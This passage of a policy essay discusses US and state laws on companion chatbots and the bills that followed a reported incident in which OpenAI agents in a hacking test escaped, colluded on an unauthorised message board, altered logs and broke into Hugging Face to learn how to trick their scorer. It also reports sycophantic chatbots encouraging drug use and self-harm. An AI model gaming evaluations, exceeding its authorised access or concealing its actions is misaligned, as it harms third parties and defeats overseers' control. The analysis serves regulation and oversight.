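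Both laws exempt customer service bots, though one that runs on a general model might also discuss a customer's divorce. New York's exemption depends on the purpose for which the business uses the bot. California's doesn't specify whose use matters, so a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover a bot that a lonely customer chats with every night.

California's law exempts a video game innkeeper that can only discuss the swords it sells. The innkeeper loses the exemption if it can discuss mental health, even if no player has ever raised the subject. New York's law doesn't cover the innkeeper in the first place, because the character doesn't ask about the player's feelings or personal life. A character that befriends the player and asks about school could be a companion under both laws.

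California likewise exempts a smart speaker only if it does not sustain a relationship with the user, and such a speaker would probably not meet the definition of a companion chatbot anyway. The exemption might help a newer speaker whose assistant chats but keeps no memory of past conversations, but it would not cover one that remembers its owner's troubles.

### The veto of AB 1064

On 13 October 2025, the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. This included encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, offering therapy without professional supervision, and putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of facts or safety.

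Opponents, led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that the bill defined a companion so broadly that it would shut minors out of general AI models, including tutors and translation tools. They said that a chatbot with no information about a child's eating disorder could encourage it by giving ordinary advice on healthy eating. They also asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who wants to know whether Santa is real.

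Newsom largely agreed. In his message, he called the reported conversations abhorrent but said the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on these tools for minors, who need to learn to use AI safely. He promised to work on another bill the following year.

AB 1064 took its definition from New York's law, with the same three conditions, so it was if anything narrower than the one in SB 243, which Newsom signed. But AB 1064 would have put a heavier burden on companies it covered by accident. They might have had to turn away every child, while a company that SB 243 covers by accident has to write a protocol and show some notices.

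The standard was also very demanding. Suppose a chatbot encourages disordered eating in one reply out of 10 million, and children receive 100 million replies a day. It would do so about ten times a day, so the company could foresee it. No current language model is reliable enough to make such replies impossible. Newsom was probably right about the bill's effect, but a requirement to test for these behaviours and keep them below some rate would have avoided the problem while still protecting children.

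The bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, had argued that companion features often appear in products not intended as companions. After the veto, the group's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed lobbying and quoted the group's founder, James Steyer, calling the bill "desperately needed". Salem Interactive Media's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots* reports that Steyer dismissed SB 243 as "basically a Nothing Burger", while OpenAI praised Newsom for signing it.

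On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed a set of laws that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Adam's mother, Maria Raine, brought a photograph of her son to an event for the laws that day. The laws also restrict teenagers' use of social media and let families opt out of school laptops, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). Adam's death is not evidence that school laptops are bad for children, although they may be.

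### Why the Raine case supports covering general assistants

If Sewell's death had been the only one, a legislature could reasonably have limited its law to products that imitate friends and lovers. But the suit over Adam's death concerns a general assistant, so a law that responds to both deaths but excludes assistants would not cover one of the systems that prompted it. The analysis of AB 1064 made this point and described the bill's definition as including the version of ChatGPT that Adam had used.

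The Raines' allegations also show a weakness in that definition and in New York's. The alleged harm came from ChatGPT's answers to what Adam told it. Yet whether the definitions cover ChatGPT could depend on whether it also asked him emotional questions unprompted, which matters little to the alleged harm.

Other assistants may share the cause. Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval, which can teach a model to agree with users when it should not. Researchers call this sycophancy. In one experiment the analysis describes, a chatbot told a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through a week of work. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model four days after releasing it because the model had become too flattering. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reported that a father sued Google in March 2026, alleging that its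 Gemini assistant encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life.

This evidence is limited because the Gemini suit is another allegation and companies have replaced the models of 2025 several times since. But the suspected flaw comes from a common training method, whereas the tracking error in Uber's car came from one company's code. The case is therefore fairly strong for covering assistants that remember their users and will discuss anything, but much weaker for covering a tutor that can only talk about algebra.

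After the Grok scandal, the British government took a different route to regulating general assistants by promising to extend online safety duties to all chatbots. The government worried that text chatbots might encourage suicide. The American cases can support that worry, though neither boy was British, but Grok's pictures cannot. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so a duty to deal with illegal content can cover it whether or not the chatbot counts as a companion.

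### The laws of 2026 and the GUARD Act

By August 2026, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) covered 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. Gluck and Fryc write that high-profile incidents often drove such bills. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts eleven states, including California and New York, that had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June. Hawaii has since passed one too. The laws share a basic structure, with notices and self-harm protocols for everyone and further protections for minors, but their scope varies a great deal.

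Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have the broadest definitions. They cover conversational AI that is open to the public and mainly simulates human conversation, whether or not it tries to form a relationship.

Oregon and Washington passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. FPF's *The Rest of the West* explains that Oregon's law, like New York's, covers chatbots based on how they behave, while Washington's, like California's, covers them based on what they can do. Oregon exempts systems that support the care of patients or residents. Washington exempts narrow educational tools unless they provide open-ended companionship. Washington also restricts chatbots that discourage minors from taking breaks or promote isolation from their families. These restrictions fit the Raines' allegations better than anything in SB 243, although FPF warns that some terms, such as "excessive praise", are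 vague.

Some exemptions have no obvious connection to safety. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined six bills that resembled Oregon's and found that five exempted chatbots built into another service. A suicidal teenager is in no less danger when the chatbot is inside another app, but the exemption could have spared Meta and Google from complying for some popular chatbots. Google supported three of the six bills, and its representative suggested changes to the text of Hawaii's. Google didn't respond to questions about its role in the exemptions. Georgia's bill, which is now law, had no such exemption. Arizona's governor vetoed that state's version.

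In Congress, the best-known proposal is the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in October 2025 with bereaved parents in attendance, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). The original bill defined a companion as a chatbot that gives human-like responses and is designed to encourage or facilitate simulated emotional interaction, friendship or therapy. The digital rights group EFF said this definition could cover nearly any system that sounds human, even search summaries.

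The Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously for an amended version, which appears in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026). A companion must now simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. It must also do at least one of two things:

- show persistent affection for the user, or engage with the user's emotional disclosures
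- keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity

The amendment also requires age checks only for companions, while the first version required them for every chatbot. Both versions exclude chatbots that give only limited replies on a narrow subject, so a simple service bot should be exempt. A general assistant could still count as a companion if a user confided in it for weeks and it responded like a friend, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Adam. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, still calls the bill a blanket ban in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), and objects that it treats 13-year-olds and 16-year-olds alike.

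The full Senate has not passed the bill, as far as public trackers show. The House passed its own package of children's online safety measures in June 2026, but disagreements with the Senate left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). New York's legislature passed another bill the same month. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) describes it as a ban on companions for minors, though the bill's title refers only to unsafe features. The governor had not yet signed the bill in August.

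### Whether notices and crisis referrals work

The laws rely heavily on telling people that a chatbot is not human. There is little reason to think this would have helped either boy, since people can become attached to something they know is software. Kevin Roose, who reported Sewell's case for the *New York Times*, wrote that Sewell knew the character was not a real person, and that every chat already had a notice above it that the character's words were made up. The summary of the Raines' suit gives no indication that Adam mistook ChatGPT for a human.

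Teenagers can also use a chatbot heavily without ever seeing a reminder to take a break. California's reminder appears after three hours, so a teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening, or 60 hours a month, never gets one. Washington's law would require a notice at the start of each session and another after an hour, but the notices don't have to suggest a break. FPF adds that California leaves it unclear whether a few minutes away from the screen restarts the three-hour count.

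The evidence for crisis referrals is stronger. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock studied users of Koko, an online peer-support app, whose posts suggested that they were in crisis. Only about a fifth said they were very likely to use the services the app recommended. Some users also received a short automated exchange about what was putting them off. Among those who answered a follow-up survey, this group was 23% more likely to have used a crisis service. Fewer than half answered, and the trial did not study people who had been confiding in a companion chatbot for months. Still, it suggests that a referral works better when it addresses a person's reluctance than when it only gives a phone number.

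If OpenAI's account of its 100 referrals is accurate, a duty to refer would not have been enough to save Adam, but the duty in California's law to keep the chatbot from producing harmful content might have made a difference. Sewell did not mention suicide in his last messages, so a filter that looked only at those could have missed the danger. One that took account of what he had said earlier would have had a better chance. Oregon requires "additional intervention" when a user remains in distress, but does not define the term.

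From July 2027, companies must tell California how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year and describe their protocols. The law limits the reports to this information, so they won't show how many people called a hotline. If a company's referrals double, the state won't be able to tell whether more users were in distress or the company's software had become better at detecting distress.

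## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and the bills that followed

The laws on companion chatbots apply to products that people can already use, but the system that failed in July 2026 was still inside a laboratory. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its models. During the testing, agents running on those models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to work through a task without a person directing each step. Most of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI had built for research and never meant to release.

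Within about ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress introduced four bills that they linked to the attack. Three of them probably would not have applied to the test that went wrong.

### What the agents did and why

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a weakness in a piece of software to obtain a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack.

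METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research jointly investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings for the week of 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents that were each supposed to work alone used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

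Within four hours the agents had a way to get the answers without solving the tasks. But some had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's scoring program would check how they had obtained each answer. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then added that the goal was still a solution.

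Hugging Face announced on 16 July that a swarm of AI agents had broken in, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) recounts. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. On 21 July, OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own.

### A kill switch with an exception for tests

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and said it would address the attack, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). But the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped 13 July, before either company had commented publicly. The bill looks like another proposal that was finished before an accident helped advance it.

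The bill applies to companies that let others use an AI system built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to be able to suspend or shut down the system, and would have to report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a shutdown or a milder measure. A company could ask it to reconsider but would have to comply in the meantime, and defying the order could cost $20 million a day. Shutting down a model would stop every product that runs on it, including ordinary business agents.

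A covered incident can be any of four things:

- sabotage of an instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor
- a loss of control, which includes pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend

The agents at Hugging Face fit the last description well. However, the bill counts only what happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults), and ExploitGym was a structured test. On the most natural reading of the bill, then, the department could not have ordered OpenAI to do anything.

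A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents running commands on another company's servers had clearly left one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could answer that the test was still going on. The exception is sensible, since laboratories provoke models into misbehaving on purpose, and a duty to report every instance would discourage careful testing. A few more words could have limited it to tests that harm nobody outside the laboratory. The department could not add this limit later, because the bill lets it revise the definitions of covered companies and technology, but not the definition of a covered incident.

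The bill might apply better to earlier events. OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another and reached the internet in May, during training, which is not obviously testing. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. If the bill had been law and covered it, a report would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the attack. This is the best argument for the bill, but the same reading covers far too much. OpenAI says that most cheating by its models is simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website. A model that does this in training is pursuing an unintended goal, so the company might have to report it to Homeland Security.

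The switch itself would probably have made little difference, because OpenAI could already stop its tests. It began to do so on 19 July, once it had noticed the problem, but had not known in the preceding week that it needed to.

The sponsors also cited a second episode, in which the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because they were good at hacking. The emergency power would not apply to that case either, because it requires a covered incident, and being good at hacking counts as one only if the model hides it.

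Supporters of the bill include Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", and Connor Leahy of ControlAI, who called it a great step but said that superintelligent AI would need more. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised it as a safeguard for "deployed" systems. As he says, the bill covers deployed systems, which excludes the model that did most of the hacking.

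### Standards for organisations that use agents

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's systems, verifying who built it, monitoring it and cutting off its access. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the institute would have a year to write them. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

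A typical organisation for these standards is a hospital that uses an agent to book appointments. It may well not know that a supplier has put a second agent into the hospital's billing software. OpenAI knew about its agents because it had built and started them itself. An inventory would have listed all 1,200 but would not have shown that they were communicating with one another.

Two of the proposed standards, real-time monitoring for agents that exceed their limits and tamper-proof logs, are more relevant to the accident. METR found that agents had altered some records of their actions, though not the ones investigators used for their transcripts. But according to the sponsors' summary, contractors would apply the standards to agents they buy and deploy, so the standards would not cover an internal test. They might have helped Hugging Face more, since it needed to detect unfamiliar agents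 on its own network.

Some of the bill's supporters would gain from it commercially. Infoblox, whose products manage the domain name system (the internet's address book), praised the bill for favouring standards built on that system. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, also supports it. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, welcomed it under another title, the "AI Agent Standardization and Security Act", so the word "rogue" may have been a late addition. The standards could still help organisations that don't know which agents they are running, which is a real problem but a different one from OpenAI's.

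### Senator Warner's shopping agents

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act has the least to do with the accident. He released a draft on 29 June, and its stated purpose is to promote competition and make it cheaper for consumers to switch between online services (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Goodman (2026), a law professor, discussed it on 13 July as a way to let people's own agents find the best deals and weaken the hold of large platforms.

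Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine writes that he cited the Hugging Face incident when he introduced it, although his office's long announcement, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), never mentions it. The bill covers agents that shop or manage accounts for consumers. Companies that provide these agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, protect users' data, follow users' instructions and keep records that others can audit. Outside bodies could certify that they comply. An agent taking a hacking test for its own developer serves no consumer, so the bill would not require registration for it.

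In return, large platforms would have to admit registered agents on the same terms as human users. The bill would therefore bring more agents into other companies' systems. In Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis, the lawyers Katherine Sheriff and Christopher Savage say the incident shows the value of the bill's security duties and of its power to revoke an agent's access. They also ask how far compulsory access would give attackers new ways in, and point out that the bill does not settle who pays when an agent exceeds its authority.

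Another bill in Warner's package, the Secure AI Development Act, addresses the failure much more directly. It would require a secure testing environment for the most advanced models before deployment and set up a voluntary incident-reporting system modelled on aviation's. The bill would have covered the test only if "before deployment" includes models that the developer never plans to deploy. If it does, this is the proposal most likely to have prevented the attack.

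### Liability for hacking by agents

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, assumes a human hacker. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether a company could be liable under it when an agent breaks in without being told to. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that existing law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible when no person intended the crime.

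Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change that with the AI Agent Accountability Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported its introduction on 1 October. A Chinese-language article, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), sets out the main provisions. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face the same liability if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and they failed to take reasonable precautions.

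This bill would have covered OpenAI, which was both developer and operator. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, so it could hardly deny knowing that they could. A court would have to decide whether its precautions were reasonable, and the signs it missed in May would be important evidence. The bill succeeds where the others fail because its scope depends on what an agent does to other people's computers rather than on whether the agent is for sale or under test. It could not have stopped the attack directly, but the prospect of prosecution might have made OpenAI take the signs in May more seriously.

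The bill also covers every other company that develops or operates agents. A company whose agent only sorts invoices faces little legal risk. A company that makes a capable programming agent faces more, because the same skills are useful for hacking and because it will be unclear which precautions count as "reasonable" until courts have decided some cases. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download would face even more risk, since users can remove the safeguards.

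The hearing covered much more than OpenAI. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, describes the hearing's subject as rogue agents and how to hold developers liable for them. But Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a security company, told senators about an AI model that had guided an attacker into a water utility's control network. That case involved a human criminal, whom existing law already covers. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. These dangers may all be serious, but they have different causes and remedies.

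Hawley's demand for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party and with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). In early September American officials were urging other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation, Sabin notes, and other AI bills had made little progress in Congress.

| Bill | Main target | Would it have governed OpenAI's test? | Last reported stage |
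|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Largest commercial developers | Doubtful | House committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations that use agents | Probably not | Introduced in the House |
| AI AGENT Act | Consumer agents and online platforms | No | Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Yes | Introduced in the Senate |

PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the House bill as H.R. 9917. On 6 August Lieu said that Congress had to pass it this year because agents were still hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). None of the four bills seems to have become law by early December. Any that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

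A much broader proposal would have covered the test. In September Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Because the bill applies to development, it would cover even a model that OpenAI kept to itself. It would also stop a lot of work that has nothing to do with hacking.

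### Investigations under existing law

On 3 August, without waiting for Congress, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep all its records of the incident and said it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August and California issued one on 30 September, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, referred to "incidents" in the plural and said he was also watching whether the rest of the industry obeyed the state's laws.

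California sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). As with Italy's order against ChatGPT, officials using existing laws acted faster than legislators and targeted the company whose system had failed. Consumer law is not well suited to a break-in at another company, though it may apply to anything OpenAI told its customers about safety.

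The EU's AI Act may have the same gap as the Kill Switch Act. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, that some lawyers argue this exempts OpenAI's test.

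The exemption arguably does not apply, because it excludes testing in real-world conditions and Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. But OpenAI had not meant to test anything there. It would be strange if a company could lose the exemption by accident, but also if it could keep the exemption by being careless. The Commission may have an easier case over GPT-5.6 Sol, a second OpenAI model that accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, if OpenAI was already offering that model in Europe.

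Despite the argument, the Commission had reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as December.

### One company's lapses or a flaw that laboratories share

Critics of the industry blame poor security for many of the recent hacks by agents, according to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026). OpenAI's own account supports this criticism. After agents overloaded an internal server in early July, the company rebuilt it and resumed testing. The leaders handling that problem did not know about the message board, although another team had seen signs of it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed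 or failed to act on. The Next Web adds that a June alert did not stop the test either. On this view, regulators should punish OpenAI and make it repair its systems, much as they did with Cruise.

Later disclosures make that reading harder to accept on its own. Within two weeks of OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking tests, Cohen and colleagues write. Those three cases closely resemble OpenAI's. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and Dempsey cites one account that puts the number in the tens of thousands. It is hard to judge danger from that last figure without knowing how many times the companies ran their agents, and which incidents involved a model looking up an answer rather than breaking into a company. The unreported harms in gene therapy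 trials raised the same difficulty.

According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. That means the models were pursuing something their developer did not want, and the barriers around them were too weak. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing and exploiting their surroundings. Other laboratories train models in similar ways, so this flaw is probably common. OpenAI has an interest in calling the attack a "warning shot" for the whole world, because that spreads the blame. The independent investigation cannot settle how much blame the company deserves, since its agreement with OpenAI did not cover the quality of the safeguards.

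The two readings are compatible, because if agents got out of hacking tests at several companies, weak containment is itself a shared cause. There is fairly strong evidence of weak containment at laboratories that test powerful models for hacking, and that evidence supports a rule about how they isolate and monitor those tests.

The incident is much weaker evidence about ordinary business agents. Some run on similar models and may have learned the same tendency to cheat. But OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards, told its agents to attack software, set them tasks they could not solve, and let them keep trying for a very long time, and few businesses do any of these things.

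Numbers matter as well. Suppose that each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ = 0.70, or 70%,

and with a shared message board one success can be enough for all of them. For a business with ten agents, the chance is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 0.01, or 1%.

In an invented example where 100,000 businesses each ran ten such agents, an agent would still escape at about 1,000 of them, which would justify some general precautions. But the example assumes that an agent booking appointments is as likely to try to escape as one told to hack.

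METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers, for the "motives" behind them and how training produced those motives. This would help show which other systems share the cause. Such investigations may not stay possible for long. Investigators worked out why the agents attacked Hugging Face largely by reading the agents' written reasoning. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, warned at the September hearing that within 12 months models might develop a language that people cannot understand, 葉 reports.

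## Whether rules drawn wider than the accident help or harm

The bills that followed the Hugging Face attack reached Congress while people were still finding out which other laboratories had the same weakness. Scholars of financial law have long argued about whether legislatures should act so soon. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks laws written in a crisis are usually flawed and should expire unless lawmakers renew them. John Coffee, of Columbia, thinks there would be very few reforms without crises, and that expiry dates would undo those reforms. They write about banks and auditors, but their question applies to any accident that leads to rules for companies that did not fail.

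### Romano's case for laws that expire

A legislator who wants to be re-elected has to act after a financial crash, even though nobody yet knows what caused it. Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, argues that Congress therefore turns to proposals already written for a different problem. Kingdon's theory describes the same pattern, but Romano treats it as a reason to distrust the resulting legislation.

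Her clearest example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at several large companies. One section requires an outside auditor to vouch for a company's internal controls, the checks that keep its accounts accurate. Congress borrowed this requirement from a 1991 banking law, and nobody analysed whether it suited public companies of every size. The requirement proved very expensive for small companies, and Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest.

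A law written after a crisis can cover thousands of uninvolved parties and still leave out a system that failed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the American response to the financial crisis, ran to 848 pages and ordered regulators to write 400 rules. By its first anniversary, they had missed 104 deadlines. Yet the act did nothing about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies that Romano places at the centre of the crisis.

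Romano's other example weakens the idea that haste is the main problem. The Basel accords are international rules on how much capital banks must hold. Central bankers and other specialists spent six years on the second version, with no crisis and little press attention to hurry them. According to Romano, the accords encouraged banks worldwide to hold large amounts of mortgages and government debt, which made the financial crisis worse. If experts with plenty of time can make a mistake like that, waiting an extra year before legislating may not help much.

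Romano accepts this and concludes that laws should be easier to correct. Under this proposal, a financial law would lapse after five or six years unless Congress re-enacted it. Before the vote, a panel of independent experts would judge the law against criteria written into it. Regulators could also grant exemptions and test different rules on a small scale. Romano and Levin make the same case in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*, using ideas from evolutionary biology.

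### Coffee's reply

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, starts from the economist Mancur Olson's theory of groups. Investors are numerous and scattered, and each has little at stake in any one rule. Banks are few, rich and well organised, so in normal times they win. A crisis makes the public angry enough for a political entrepreneur to briefly organise investors. The public then loses interest, and the industry weakens the new law through soft rules, timid enforcement and repeal. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

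After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required US regulators to limit pay schemes that reward bankers for taking risks. Coffee (2018) points out in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* that they drafted elaborate rules but adopted none. Europe acted more slowly but gave up much less of its regulation, perhaps because no single party can control the EU.

Coffee admits that hurried laws can be too broad. Dodd-Frank imposed close supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets, a threshold Coffee thinks was probably too low. Congress later raised it to $250 billion, which may be too high. But Coffee argues that such errors usually disappear quickly.

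Coffee notes that regulators relaxed the auditing rule for smaller companies in 2006, four years after the act. Romano replies that they did so largely because Congress was threatening to step in, and that the exemption itself did not come until 2010. Romano's argument is stronger, since four years is a long time for a small company that pays for the audit every year.

Coffee has the better argument about expiry dates. Suppose that, some years after a crisis, the House, the Senate and the president each have a 70% chance of supporting the law. If the law is permanent, its opponents need all three to repeal it, so the chance that it survives is

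1 − 0.3³ = 0.97, or 97%.

If it lapses unless renewed, its supporters need all three, and the chance falls to

0.7³ = 0.34, or 34%.

The example exaggerates the difference by treating the three as independent, when one party often controls them all. But it shows that an expiry date does much more than prompt reconsideration, since a law that each of the three would probably support could easily lapse.

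Romano answers that investors have powerful allies even in quiet times, including unions, public pension funds and the lawyers who bring shareholder suits. Experience is also somewhat reassuring. Thirty-five American states passed laws in the late 1970s that made agencies justify their existence periodically, and none of these reviews closed a major agency. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. But the security agencies supported those powers. A rule that costs a rich industry money and protects people who have forgotten about it would be harder to renew.

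Both scholars assume that major financial laws need a crisis to pass. Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, tested this by measuring how important each law was, partly by how often other documents cite it. The claim held strongly for securities laws but much less well for banking laws. Reformers may therefore have more opportunities in ordinary years than Coffee assumes, which would make it less urgent to pass everything at once after a disaster.

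*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) studied ten cases from offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. The responses ranged from cosmetic changes that hid inaction to new incentives and reorganised agencies. Its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, adds that some disasters change little, perhaps including Hurricane Katrina, and that some major rules, such as the American acid rain programme of 1990, did not follow a crisis. On this evidence, it makes little sense to support or oppose laws prompted by crises as a class.

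### When the odds stop mattering

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) gives a psychological reason to expect rules that are too wide. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it is and give little thought to how likely it is. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the typical person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the figures were $1 and $18.

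Probability neglect differs from availability, which makes people overestimate a probability. Better statistics can correct an overestimate, but they do little for someone who isn't using the probability at all. Such a person will hardly care that a system covered by the rules is a hundred times less likely to fail than the one that had the accident. Sunstein worries that governments respond to public demand by regulating heavily for little gain, and he wants institutions that resist that demand. American courts, for example, have struck down rules when an agency could not show a significant risk.

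Sunstein himself makes two important qualifications. First, planning for the worst case may be sensible when nobody can assign a probability. This is arguably true of some failures of advanced AI. Second, strong emotion can correct a tendency to worry too little about a risk. People on flood plains tend not to buy insurance unless there has been a flood recently, and Sunstein observes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that reminding people of cases that went badly makes them more likely to protect themselves. An accident may therefore raise public concern to the right level rather than past it, and only measuring the results can show which has happened.

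### Proof that drugs work, after thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy, mostly in Europe. It never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, judged its testing inadequate and blocked it under existing law. But its maker's American partner had given out more than 2.5 million tablets for "experimental" use, with almost no supervision, and doctors did not have to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that about 20,000 Americans received it, 624 of them known to be pregnant, and that ten babies were born with deformities as a result.

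Congress responded in 1962 with amendments that gave the FDA control over tests on people, including a requirement for consent. Those rules fit the accident well. The amendments also required companies to prove that every new drug is effective as well as safe. That requirement had nothing to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The idea came from hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver had begun in 1959 about expensive drugs of doubtful value.

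*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) is the best-known attempt to measure what the amendments cost. Peltzman, an economist, counted "new chemical entities", which are drugs with a formula nobody had sold before. Most other new drugs combined existing ones.

| Average per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
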